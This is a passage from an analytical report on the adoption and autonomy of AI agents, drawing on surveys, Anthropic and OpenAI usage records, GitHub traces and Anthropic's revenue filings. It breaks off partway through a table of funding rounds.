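Chatbots remain much more widespread than agents. Among all respondents, 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents and a similar share for coding agents. Agents have clearly not replaced chatbots, though the gap doesn't show that buyers prefer them, since a company can have both. Coding agents have begun to replace some software purchases. Nearly a third of respondents (32%) said their organisation had decided against buying at least one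 software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

In 2026, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39% in McKinsey's previous survey, *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). Yet 80% of the 2026 respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. One explanation is that saved time adds to profit only when the employer fills it with other work or stops paying for it. About a fifth of respondents also said that running costs already limited their organisation's use of AI. These figures cover AI of every kind, so they don't show whether firms with agents did better than firms with chatbots.

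Respondents overestimated how often AI would lead to job cuts. In 2025, 32% of those whose organisations used AI expected it to shrink the workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain the gap. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has since risen to 39%. If respondents have overestimated by the same proportion again, about 17% will report cuts in 2027.

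Even 14% is higher than the official surveys found. The Census Bureau found cuts at 2% of firms, though it asked about six months instead of a year. In the ONS survey, medium-sized businesses were the most likely to report cuts, at just under 7%. The larger organisations in McKinsey's survey use more AI and have more jobs to cut. A firm can also cut staff by giving better tools to the people who stay, so job cuts are at best indirect evidence that agents have taken over the work.

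### Zapier on how much agents finish alone

Zapier, which sells AI agents and other software for connecting applications and automating work between them, has polled managers about agents two years running. *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (Steele, 2026) reports the answers of 513 American managers and executives in September 2026 and 514 in October 2025. All of them worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees and had used AI professionally. Excluding managers who had not used AI professionally probably raises the results.

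The share using or testing agents rose from 72% to 88%. The share using agents in production, meaning for real work, rose from 40% to 71%, while the share still testing them fell from 32% to 17%.

Far fewer organisations let agents finish tasks on their own. Among leaders whose organisations use agents, 30% said that the agents complete more than 60% of their assigned tasks without human intervention. This is one of the few survey questions about work that agents do without human approval. The answers are still managers' estimates, and managers may not know how often staff step in, or may leave out employees who check the results afterwards.

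Some of these agents may really be tools. In both years, the most common uses were analysing and summarising documents, and extracting and entering data. Zapier's figures don't separate a tool's work, such as summarising a contract for a lawyer, from an agent's, such as entering the contract's terms in a database.

Steele also compared organisations by how they had set up their agents. Where more than half of the agents were part of a larger automated workflow, 77% of leaders said the agents finished more than 60% of tasks unaided, compared with 8% of leaders elsewhere. Zapier sells automated workflows, so this result favours its product. The workflows also may not have caused the difference, because predictable tasks are both the easiest to build into a workflow and more likely to be finished by agents without help.

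The definition of finishing a task also matters here. In Steele's example, an agent reads a support ticket, looks up the customer's account and classifies the problem. Fixed rules then send any billing dispute to an employee. The agent has completed its task unaided, but the employee still has to settle the dispute.

Agents spread fastest in finance departments, where use rose from 24% to 41%, though use remained higher in operations (59%) and customer support (57%). If Gwern is right, work where mistakes do little harm should move to agents first, and mistakes in finance are often expensive. But an agent in a finance department may only read invoices, so the increase there is weak evidence against him.

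### Renamed software and cancelled projects

Agent washing, the relabelling that Gartner warned buyers about, can raise the share of firms that report using agents without any change in how people work. Suppose a shop bought a chatbot in 2022 to answer questions about delivery times, and the supplier renames it a "service agent" in 2026. A manager who told a pollster in 2025 that the shop had no agents may now say in good faith that it has one. If suppliers renamed a tool this way at one firm in ten, the reported share could rise by up to ten percentage points.

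The word "AI" has the same problem. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a presentation at a symposium of the UN's telecommunications agency, lists as one difficulty of measurement that many products now contain AI or claim to. A precise definition such as McKinsey's helps only if respondents know how their software works, and DSIT's interviews suggest that many don't.

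Projects can also fail after firms report them in surveys. In June 2025, Gartner forecast that firms would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. Gartner sells advice to technology buyers, and the forecast period does not end for another year.

Gartner's forecast is compatible with the growth that McKinsey and Zapier found. A company that starts ten agent projects and cancels four still has six, so it will still report in surveys that it uses agents. A high cancellation rate also would not refute Gwern's argument, unless the firms permanently returned to non-agent tools.

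### Changes within the same survey

Change over time is easier to judge by comparing different years of the same survey than by comparing two different surveys. If the question stays the same, a loose definition of "agent" or an unrepresentative sample distorts each year's result in much the same way. Relabelling is an exception, because the distortion grows as more suppliers rename their products as agents.

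The New York Fed (2026) reports the steepest recent rise in general AI use. It surveys businesses in its region every August and leaves out those that use AI only to search for information. The share of manufacturers using AI almost doubled in a year, to 51%, but more than 90% of manufacturers described their investment in AI as minimal to modest.

The comparable figures for agents cover only adoption. Steele gives the 30% figure only for 2026, and McKinsey's stages track how widely an organisation uses agents, not how often people approve what the agents do. The surveys therefore don't show whether human approval is becoming less common, as Gwern's argument implies it should as models improve.

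| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics Canada | Businesses using AI | 12.2% (spring 2025) | 19.2% (spring 2026) |
| ONS | UK firms with 10 or more staff using AI | About 12% (September 2023) | About 35% (June 2026) |
| New York Fed | Manufacturers in its region using AI | 26% (August 2025) | 51% (August 2026) |
| Allen, from the Real-Time Population Survey | US workers using generative AI in their job | 31% (November 2024) | 41% (November 2025) |
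| Tinkoff and colleagues | Large organisations scaling agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Smaller organisations scaling agents | About 22% (2025) | 22% (2026) |
| Steele | Large US organisations with agents in production | 40% (October 2025) | 71% (September 2026) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents crediting AI with some operating profit | 39% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
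| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents expecting AI to cut jobs within a year | 32% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

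## Usage records of how much freedom agents are given

Companies that run AI agents can check their logs to see how often the agents finish work alone, while managers who answer surveys can only estimate it.

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic used two sets of records. One came from Claude Code, its coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other came from its public API, through which other firms' software uses Claude. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, such as editing a file or sending a message, and could not reliably join them into sessions.

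### How long Claude Code works before it stops

A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts work on an instruction and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Suppose a programmer at the lamp shop asks for a fix to the returns page, and Claude edits files and runs tests for three minutes before reporting back. That turn lasts three minutes, however long the fix would have taken the programmer.

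Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A typical session has about four turns, so a typical user would see a turn that long about once in 250 sessions.

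Anthropic attributes the steady median to the product's rapid growth. New users give Claude less freedom, so their arrival can hold the median down while existing users delegate more. Faster models also shorten turns by finishing the same work sooner. But the records fit a simpler explanation equally well, that most people wanted small jobs done in both October and January.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. If the return to work contributed, the January peak overstates how far autonomy had grown in paid work.

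### Less approval, more interruption

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which is level 2 on the refund scale. Users can also let it run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

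The two trends are compatible because users can stop a mistake either by refusing approval or by interrupting. A newcomer who reviews every step can refuse to let Claude delete a file, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they switch approval off, they can save the file only by interrupting. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

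Users sometimes interrupt agents for reasons other than careful supervision. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

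The figures also do not prove that experience itself makes people more trusting, because heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. Even these users left full automatic approval off in more than half of their sessions.

Claude also limits its own freedom by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

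A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions overall, about eight when the user kept control of the details, and 16 when Claude did most of the planning.

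People who knew their subject well delegated more per instruction. An expert's instruction set off 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's. Novices' sessions reached a verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. This complicates Gwern's comparison with chess, where the human player eventually became a source of errors. In these sessions, a knowledgeable person still seems to improve the outcome, mainly by knowing what to ask for.

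### Almost a million tool calls

For other kinds of work, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude classify each one.

| What Claude looked for | Share of tool calls |
| --- | --- |
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| Some form of human involvement | 73% |
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| An action that appears irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

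"Human involvement" is a looser test than approval, and even by that test the 73% is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent may be sorting customers' messages, which contain human writing although nobody is supervising the agent. However, a firm's employee may review the result later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

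The other figures depend heavily on counting calls instead of jobs. For example, a coding agent might make 200 calls to fix the returns page, all of them reversible, while a refund agent makes five, the last of which emails the customer. Software engineering would then account for 98% of the calls but only half of the jobs. The email, the only irreversible action, would make up 0.5% of the calls but occur in one of the two jobs. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents work with many steps, which includes most coding.

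Humans were less involved in harder tasks. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One reason may be that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Experienced users may also account for a larger share of complex tasks.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Some of the most autonomous groups of calls carried little risk, such as checking that a computer system was running (autonomy 8.0, risk 1.1) and sending meeting reminders (7.6 and 1.7). Retrieving patients' medical records scored higher for risk (4.4) and much lower for autonomy (3.2). These examples fit the forecast that people will stop requiring approval first where errors do little harm, but Anthropic picked them from the extremes, so they do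 not show a general pattern. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy, as Gwern's argument about speed would suggest, though Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls the deployment overhang. If the gap is large, agents could take over much more work without further progress in AI, because users would only have to change their settings.

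The longest turns grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that users were gradually making use of abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

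The comparison with METR's estimate is weak, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Five hours is how long the task takes a person, while 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. If an agent did five hours of human work in 20 minutes, it would use all of its measured ability in a fairly short turn. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, in tests where failure harms nobody. If a check costs $5 and catches 70% of errors, as in the earlier example, an agent that fails half the time is worth checking whenever an error would cost more than about $14.

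The staff figures may show only that Claude's freedom kept pace with its ability, since people would have had less to correct if it succeeded more often. The steady growth in long turns is better evidence, but product improvements and a change in the jobs people gave Claude could also explain that growth. Many turns are short because the job is small, such as changing one line of code, not because the user is limiting Claude's autonomy.

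Anthropic (2026) provided stronger support in June, when it compared its products in an edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Claude rated its own autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, its ratings were higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, compared with a single instruction in Claude Code.

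Claude Code sessions use the most capable models more often, but this does not explain the whole gap. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range Claude model, autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. So people gave similar models more freedom in one product than in another, as the deployment overhang implies. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who choose Claude Code may also write different blog posts or care less about the wording.

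Claude produced all these ratings, and privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations to check them. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits if customers conclude that they could delegate more, and in the February study it argued against rules that would require people to approve every action. But it also benefits from showing that its agents are well supervised, and it published most of the reasons for doubt given here. A deployment overhang probably exists, but these records are not enough to estimate its size reliably.

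### Records since February 2026

Anthropic said it would extend the February analysis over time, but its June and October reports measure other things, so the figures for automatic approval, interruptions and human involvement have not been updated. The later records clearly show that agents are doing more work, but they are much less clear on whether people are manually approving less of it.

The newest records come from inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Agent hours first exceeded human hours in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

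This is the bottleneck that Amdahl's law predicts. In the earlier example of a 100-minute task that includes a 20-minute check, the check takes 80% of the total time once AI does the rest 16 times faster. Waiting is not always a problem, though. An employee who runs six agents leaves five idle while answering the sixth, and an agent that waits overnight delays only its own task.

Anthropic's employees responded partly by building ways to supervise more agents at once. The share of their sessions spent managing agents, including building monitoring tools, rose from 10% to 22%. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so much of it probably goes unread. Yet people remained the bottleneck, which means that Anthropic was under strong pressure to remove them but had not done so. Few firms have staff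 as familiar with agents as Anthropic's, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary offices.

### OpenAI's records of Codex

OpenAI's agent Codex spread quickly in the first half of 2026. By June it had more than five million weekly users, about 20% of whom were knowledge workers other than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of the text generated by Codex and ChatGPT, counted in tokens, came from Codex. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for OpenAI as an employee or paid contractor.

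| Accounts | Active users who used Codex, in 28 days to June 2026 | Share of tokens from Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The token shares make the shift look larger than it is for most people, because a few heavy users generate most of the tokens. Suppose one engineer produces a million tokens with Codex and nine others produce 10,000 each with ChatGPT. Codex then accounts for 92% of the tokens, although nine of the ten engineers don't use it. In the organisations for which OpenAI had good data on job titles, Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' tokens, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their tokens from it.

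A switch to Codex is also an imperfect sign of a switch from tool to agent, because some people use Codex to ask questions and some use ChatGPT to carry out tasks. In one week of June, about 40% of Codex turns involved no tool call, and 22% of ChatGPT turns involved at least one.

People have started to give Codex much larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who requested a task of at least an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. A model estimated these times from the requests of a small sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The estimates cover the tasks people requested, whether or not Codex completed them. Part of the rise could come from people making more requests, which makes at least one large request more likely.

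Running time grew too, especially among the heaviest users. At the 99th percentile, an OpenAI employee's agents ran for a combined 71 hours a day in June, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock and up nearly 88% since early April. Outside the company, the 99th percentile rose by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours a day. Around two-thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once during the week Johnston and colleagues examined.

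These trends are what one would expect if people were letting agents work more freely, but none of them measures whether people approve the agents' work before using it. A programmer can give Codex an eight-hour task and then read every line of the result.

### Delegation in chat, and agents in the browser

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring delegation over time. It divides conversations into "automation", in which Claude does a task with little input from the user, and "augmentation", in which the user learns, gets feedback or works on something with Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business uses of its API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat service.

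Chat then became slightly more collaborative. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the share of augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) also found a slight increase in augmentation on the API in its March report. PPC Land attributes a sharp fall in API automation to a change in how workflows were classified, so the fall is weak evidence of a change in customers' behavior. The main text of the June edition gives no new overall split between augmentation and automation.

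This may not count against the idea that people delegate more as models improve. The Decoder reports that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. If delegated work moves to another product, chat looks more collaborative even though nobody has changed their habits. For example, if half of 100 conversations are automated and ten of the automated ones move to Claude Code, augmentation's share of chat rises from 50% to 56%.

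Automation, as the index defines it, also differs from a tool becoming an agent. The index counts "Translate this document" as automation because the user contributes little, but Claude is still a tool in that exchange.

Johnston and colleagues summarise two studies by Yang and colleagues of Perplexity's records, which concern agents that act on websites. The first study found that people used Perplexity's browser agent for many kinds of tasks, including work, learning, shopping and travel. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that the agent's users are mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. The second study compared similar tasks in Perplexity's search product and in Computer, its more autonomous product. Computer did much more of the work itself and finished sooner, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. The extra tasks may be useful, but they are not conversions if nobody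 did them before.

Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, unlike Perplexity's browser agent, Comet. A person who switched from ChatGPT Agent to Comet would give up some control without having decided to trust AI more.

### Agent-written code on GitHub

Researchers outside the AI companies can count the traces that coding agents leave on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Many agents sign the changes they help write or leave a configuration file in the project. Users can remove these traces, so the counts are probably too low.

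*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that between 15% and 19% of projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects and put the share at 22–29%, an estimate that *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) dates to February 2026. A project counts whether an agent wrote most of it or only a few changes.

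Agents' share of the changes themselves was smaller but grew faster. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes 1.6% of changes in December 2025 and 6.7% in March 2026 to AI, excluding those made by older, simpler bots. Claude Code made half of the AI-attributed changes in the paper's latest data.

Developers use agents most in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents in use throughout its sample of newly created projects, and agents had written many of the projects almost entirely. Anthropic's statement that agent activity on GitHub had more than doubled is based on this follow-up study, which compared new projects with an earlier sample of projects in general. Established projects, where agents have to fit in with existing code and reviewers, may have changed much less.

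GitHub's records show which agent-written code a project accepted and what happened to it afterward. They reveal little about how closely anyone read the code before accepting it, which the providers' logs show better. *Who Finishes the Job?* follows the repairs that people and agents make after a project accepts an agent's code. A provider's log may record a session as a success even if an employee later spends a day repairing the agent's work.

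### Why software came first

Coding is well ahead of other work in all these records. On Anthropic's API, no other field accounted for more than a few per cent of tool calls. Johnston and colleagues point out that software is already digital, divides into many separate pieces and produces results that people can verify. An agent can read, change and run code without anyone having to scan a form or telephone a supplier.

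Tests matter most for the argument about approval. A programmer can write an automatic test of whether the returns page accepts a valid order number, and the agent can run it after every change. In the earlier example of a $5 human check, if automatic tests first removed four-fifths of the errors, the threshold for checking would rise from about $357 to about $1,786. Programmers also routinely keep earlier versions of their code, so they can go back to one that worked, which lowers the cost of the remaining errors.

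Being able to restore an earlier version of the code offers less protection once the code is in use. If a change breaks a shop's returns page, restoring the old page does not bring back customers who have already given up on it. Claude rated deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6 for risk, among the highest scores in Anthropic's sample.

An agent's work is harder to check in law, medicine and finance than in software. A lawyer who wants to know whether a contract covers every likely dispute may have to study it almost as carefully as if they had written it. Anthropic therefore thinks trust in agents could grow more slowly in these fields, and leaves open whether they will follow the same path as software.

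Usage at OpenAI itself suggests that the use of agents, at least, can spread quickly. In January 2026, the company's legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work in Codex. Codex produced about 20% of their tokens by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI ran training sessions during this period and put no limit on usage. In outside organisations, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens.

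Much of this newer work consists of documents, spreadsheets and analysis. In Claude Code, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An agent may gather the material and write a whole report alone, but if a manager then reads it and decides what to do, the decision is still at level 1. Software agents more often make changes directly, for example by editing the code that runs the returns page.

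## Revenue and investment in agent products

Sales are stronger evidence of demand than usage records, which include free use and experiments. A firm seldom keeps paying a large bill for software it doesn't want. But sales are also easier to misread, because several companies may each count the same dollar as revenue.

The fullest sales figures come from Anthropic. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 before its initial public offering, covered results up to June. An amendment a week later added the third quarter.

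### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The quarterly figures below come from the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, or are calculated from it by subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
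| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

Percentage growth has slowed back to its late-2025 pace, on sales eight times as large. Growth also slowed in dollars, with revenue rising by less in the third quarter than in the second. Price cuts explain a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would have been about 52%.

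Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used an early growth figure of 45% and attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right, some customers bought a competitor's agents instead, and the slowdown is weak evidence about demand for agents in general.

Published figures for Anthropic's revenue differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they cover different periods. Sacra estimates run-rate revenue of $80 billion at the end of October 2026, which implies about $6.7 billion a month. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives $68 billion. Revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. Anthropic left its October run-rate blank in the amended filing of 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of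 short-term compute*). The $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) is the amount that the share sale raised, not revenue.

### Who pays, and how much

Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). More than 1,900 of them passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million. Anthropic counts organisations, so a bank with 5,000 users is one customer.

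Sacra reports that these large customers supplied 74% of the year's revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 for the year, or $19 a month, which is close to the price of a single basic subscription.

Anthropic's existing customers were paying about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. The figure excludes individual subscribers, and it doesn't show whether customers gave Claude to more employees, used more computing for each employee, or built Claude into a product that became popular.

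Anthropic's figures for spending per person are more useful here, although press accounts describe them differently. They cover Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, in the third quarter of 2026. The clearest account is *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. It reports that users who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500.

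The same article's summary wrongly applies the multiple of 20 to everyone who uses Claude Code. Only the heaviest 5% of users spend that much, and the figures include no average for the other 95%. The subtitle of Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) calls the lower-spending group "non-coding" users, but people who never open Claude Code may still write code in the chat window or use Cowork. The two groups therefore don't cleanly separate people who use agents from people who use tools.

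Even so, spending is strikingly concentrated. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 Enterprise users, half of whom use Claude Code, the 25 heaviest Claude Code users could spend as much as the 500 non-users combined. OpenAI's Codex records showed the same pattern of concentration.

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. The analyst plausibly attributed this to customers running more agents, which take more steps and use more tokens per task. A coding agent may read dozens of files, make a change, run the tests and try again, while a chat assistant answers a question once.

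The accounts also split revenue into usage-based charges, which brought in 79% in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions, which brought in 21%. This split doesn't separate agents from tools, because a shop could pay by usage for a tool that only drafts replies, and a programmer could run Claude Code on a subscription. The subscription share rose from 17% in 2025, even though agents were spreading fast.

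Agent revenue may soon become even harder to separate from chat revenue. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat service, so that a user can go from a simple question to a multi-step task in one conversation. After the merger, one subscription will cover both.

### Claude Code's share

Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025, reached run-rate revenue of $1 billion that November. By February 2026 that figure had risen to $2.5 billion, and businesses supplied more than half, according to Creative Strategies' *Anthropic and the Intelligence Utility Thesis*.

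Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives Anthropic's total run-rate as $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February. Claude Code therefore grew faster than the rest of the business, with its share of the total rising from roughly 11% to 18% in about three months.

Analysts kept quoting the February figure long after it was out of date. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for the second quarter, still gave $2.5 billion "and growing", although Anthropic's total passed $47 billion in May. If Claude Code had kept its 18% share of Anthropic's total, it would have reached about $14 billion by the end of October. This estimate is only an illustration, since the share may have risen or fallen a lot.

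Claude Code's revenue is also a poor measure of all the agents that run on Claude. If a software company builds a refund agent on Anthropic's API, the money counts as API revenue. And some Claude Code revenue comes from people who only ask it questions.

PitchBook sees a risk in this dependence on programmers. If businesses' spending on coding levels off, Anthropic's revenue base could narrow before revenue from other kinds of work has grown enough to compensate. This dependence also means that much of the sales evidence concerns coding, so it is a weak guide to what law firms or hospitals will pay for.

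In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison argues that the two companies found customers willing to pay properly only when they sold agents for coding and general work. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only 50 million of them, or 5.6%, were paying consumer subscribers. At $10 to $20 a month each, those subscribers would bring in $6 billion to $12 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue run-rate passed $12 billion a year that same month, with far fewer users.

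This supports the forecast that buyers will move from tools to agents, but it compares different kinds of buyers. Consumers may pay little for chat because a free version is good enough for them, while businesses may pay more for almost anything that saves staff time. A fairer comparison would look at what the same business pays for a chat assistant and for an agent. The figures for Claude Enterprise come closest to this, and there businesses clearly pay more for heavy users of the agent.

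### A large bill and a person who approves

Revenue from agent products doesn't show how autonomously the agents work. Suppose two lamp shops each pay Anthropic $2,000 a month for an agent that handles refunds. An employee approves every refund at the first shop, but nobody does at the second. The agent reads the same messages and looks up the same orders at both, so Anthropic's revenue would not change if the first shop dropped its approvals.

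Spending on agents can even rise because a firm is being careful. It might pay for a second agent to check the first one's work and still have an employee approve the result, which would double the computing without removing human review.

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its agents "Virtual Collaborators" and defines them as systems that "work alongside humans" on complex, multi-step work, a description compatible with plenty of supervision. Sacra describes Claude Code as producing changes for review. Claude Code's users also spend long hours with it, so the biggest bills often belong to people sitting at the keyboard.

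Anthropic compared Claude Code tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months to April 2026. The company's run-rate revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April, from $9 billion to $30 billion. The rise in task value is too small to explain most of that growth, which must have come from more tasks, more users or more computing per task.

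Revenue can also understate conversion. If an agent does a job that used to take a shop $3,000 of staff time, and the computing costs $100, the shop's spending on agents rises by $100. If competition then halves the price of computing, that spending falls to $50 while the agent does the same work. An economy could therefore hand over a great deal of work to agents and still spend modestly on them.

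### OpenAI, and dollars that count twice

OpenAI's sales look flatter. Fortune, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The total combines ChatGPT subscriptions, Codex and sales of models to other firms. A flat total could mean that all of these were flat, or that customers were spending more on Codex and less on chat. Two months is also too short to establish a trend.

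OpenAI's $50 billion can't be compared directly with Anthropic's $80 billion, because the two companies count sales through partners differently. If a shop buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and a $20 expense. A company that counts only what it receives would record $80 in revenue. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had included partners' sales in full, as Anthropic's figure does.

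The difference matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That share rose from about 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. The article's cost figures also put an upper limit on the possible distortion. Anthropic includes partners' fees in its sales and marketing costs, along with advertising, staff and computing for free users. Those costs came to $3.8 billion in the half-year, or 23% of revenue. Even if all of that had gone to partners, deducting the same share from an $80 billion run-rate would leave about $61 billion.

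Adding up the sales of different companies creates another kind of double counting. Spellbook, which sells AI for reviewing contracts, buys the models it uses from other companies. If a law firm pays Spellbook $100 and Spellbook spends $40 of it on a model, Spellbook and the model maker report $140 in total revenue, although the law firm spent only $100. Any estimate of the agent market that adds model makers' revenue to product makers' revenue counts this money twice.

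Some of the revenue is also unwelcome or insecure. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, which would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Sacra notes that companies often use models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them. Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own legal product. Spellbook's law firm customers still had their contracts processed by AI, so Anthropic's loss is not evidence that lawyers wanted AI to do less of the work.

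### What investors are paying for

Few companies have raised money as fast as Anthropic. It raised $124 million in its first large round in 2021, $13 billion in September 2025, and far more in each of three financings during 2026. The last was its IPO, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) ranks as the largest ever by initial proceeds.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run-rate |
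| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
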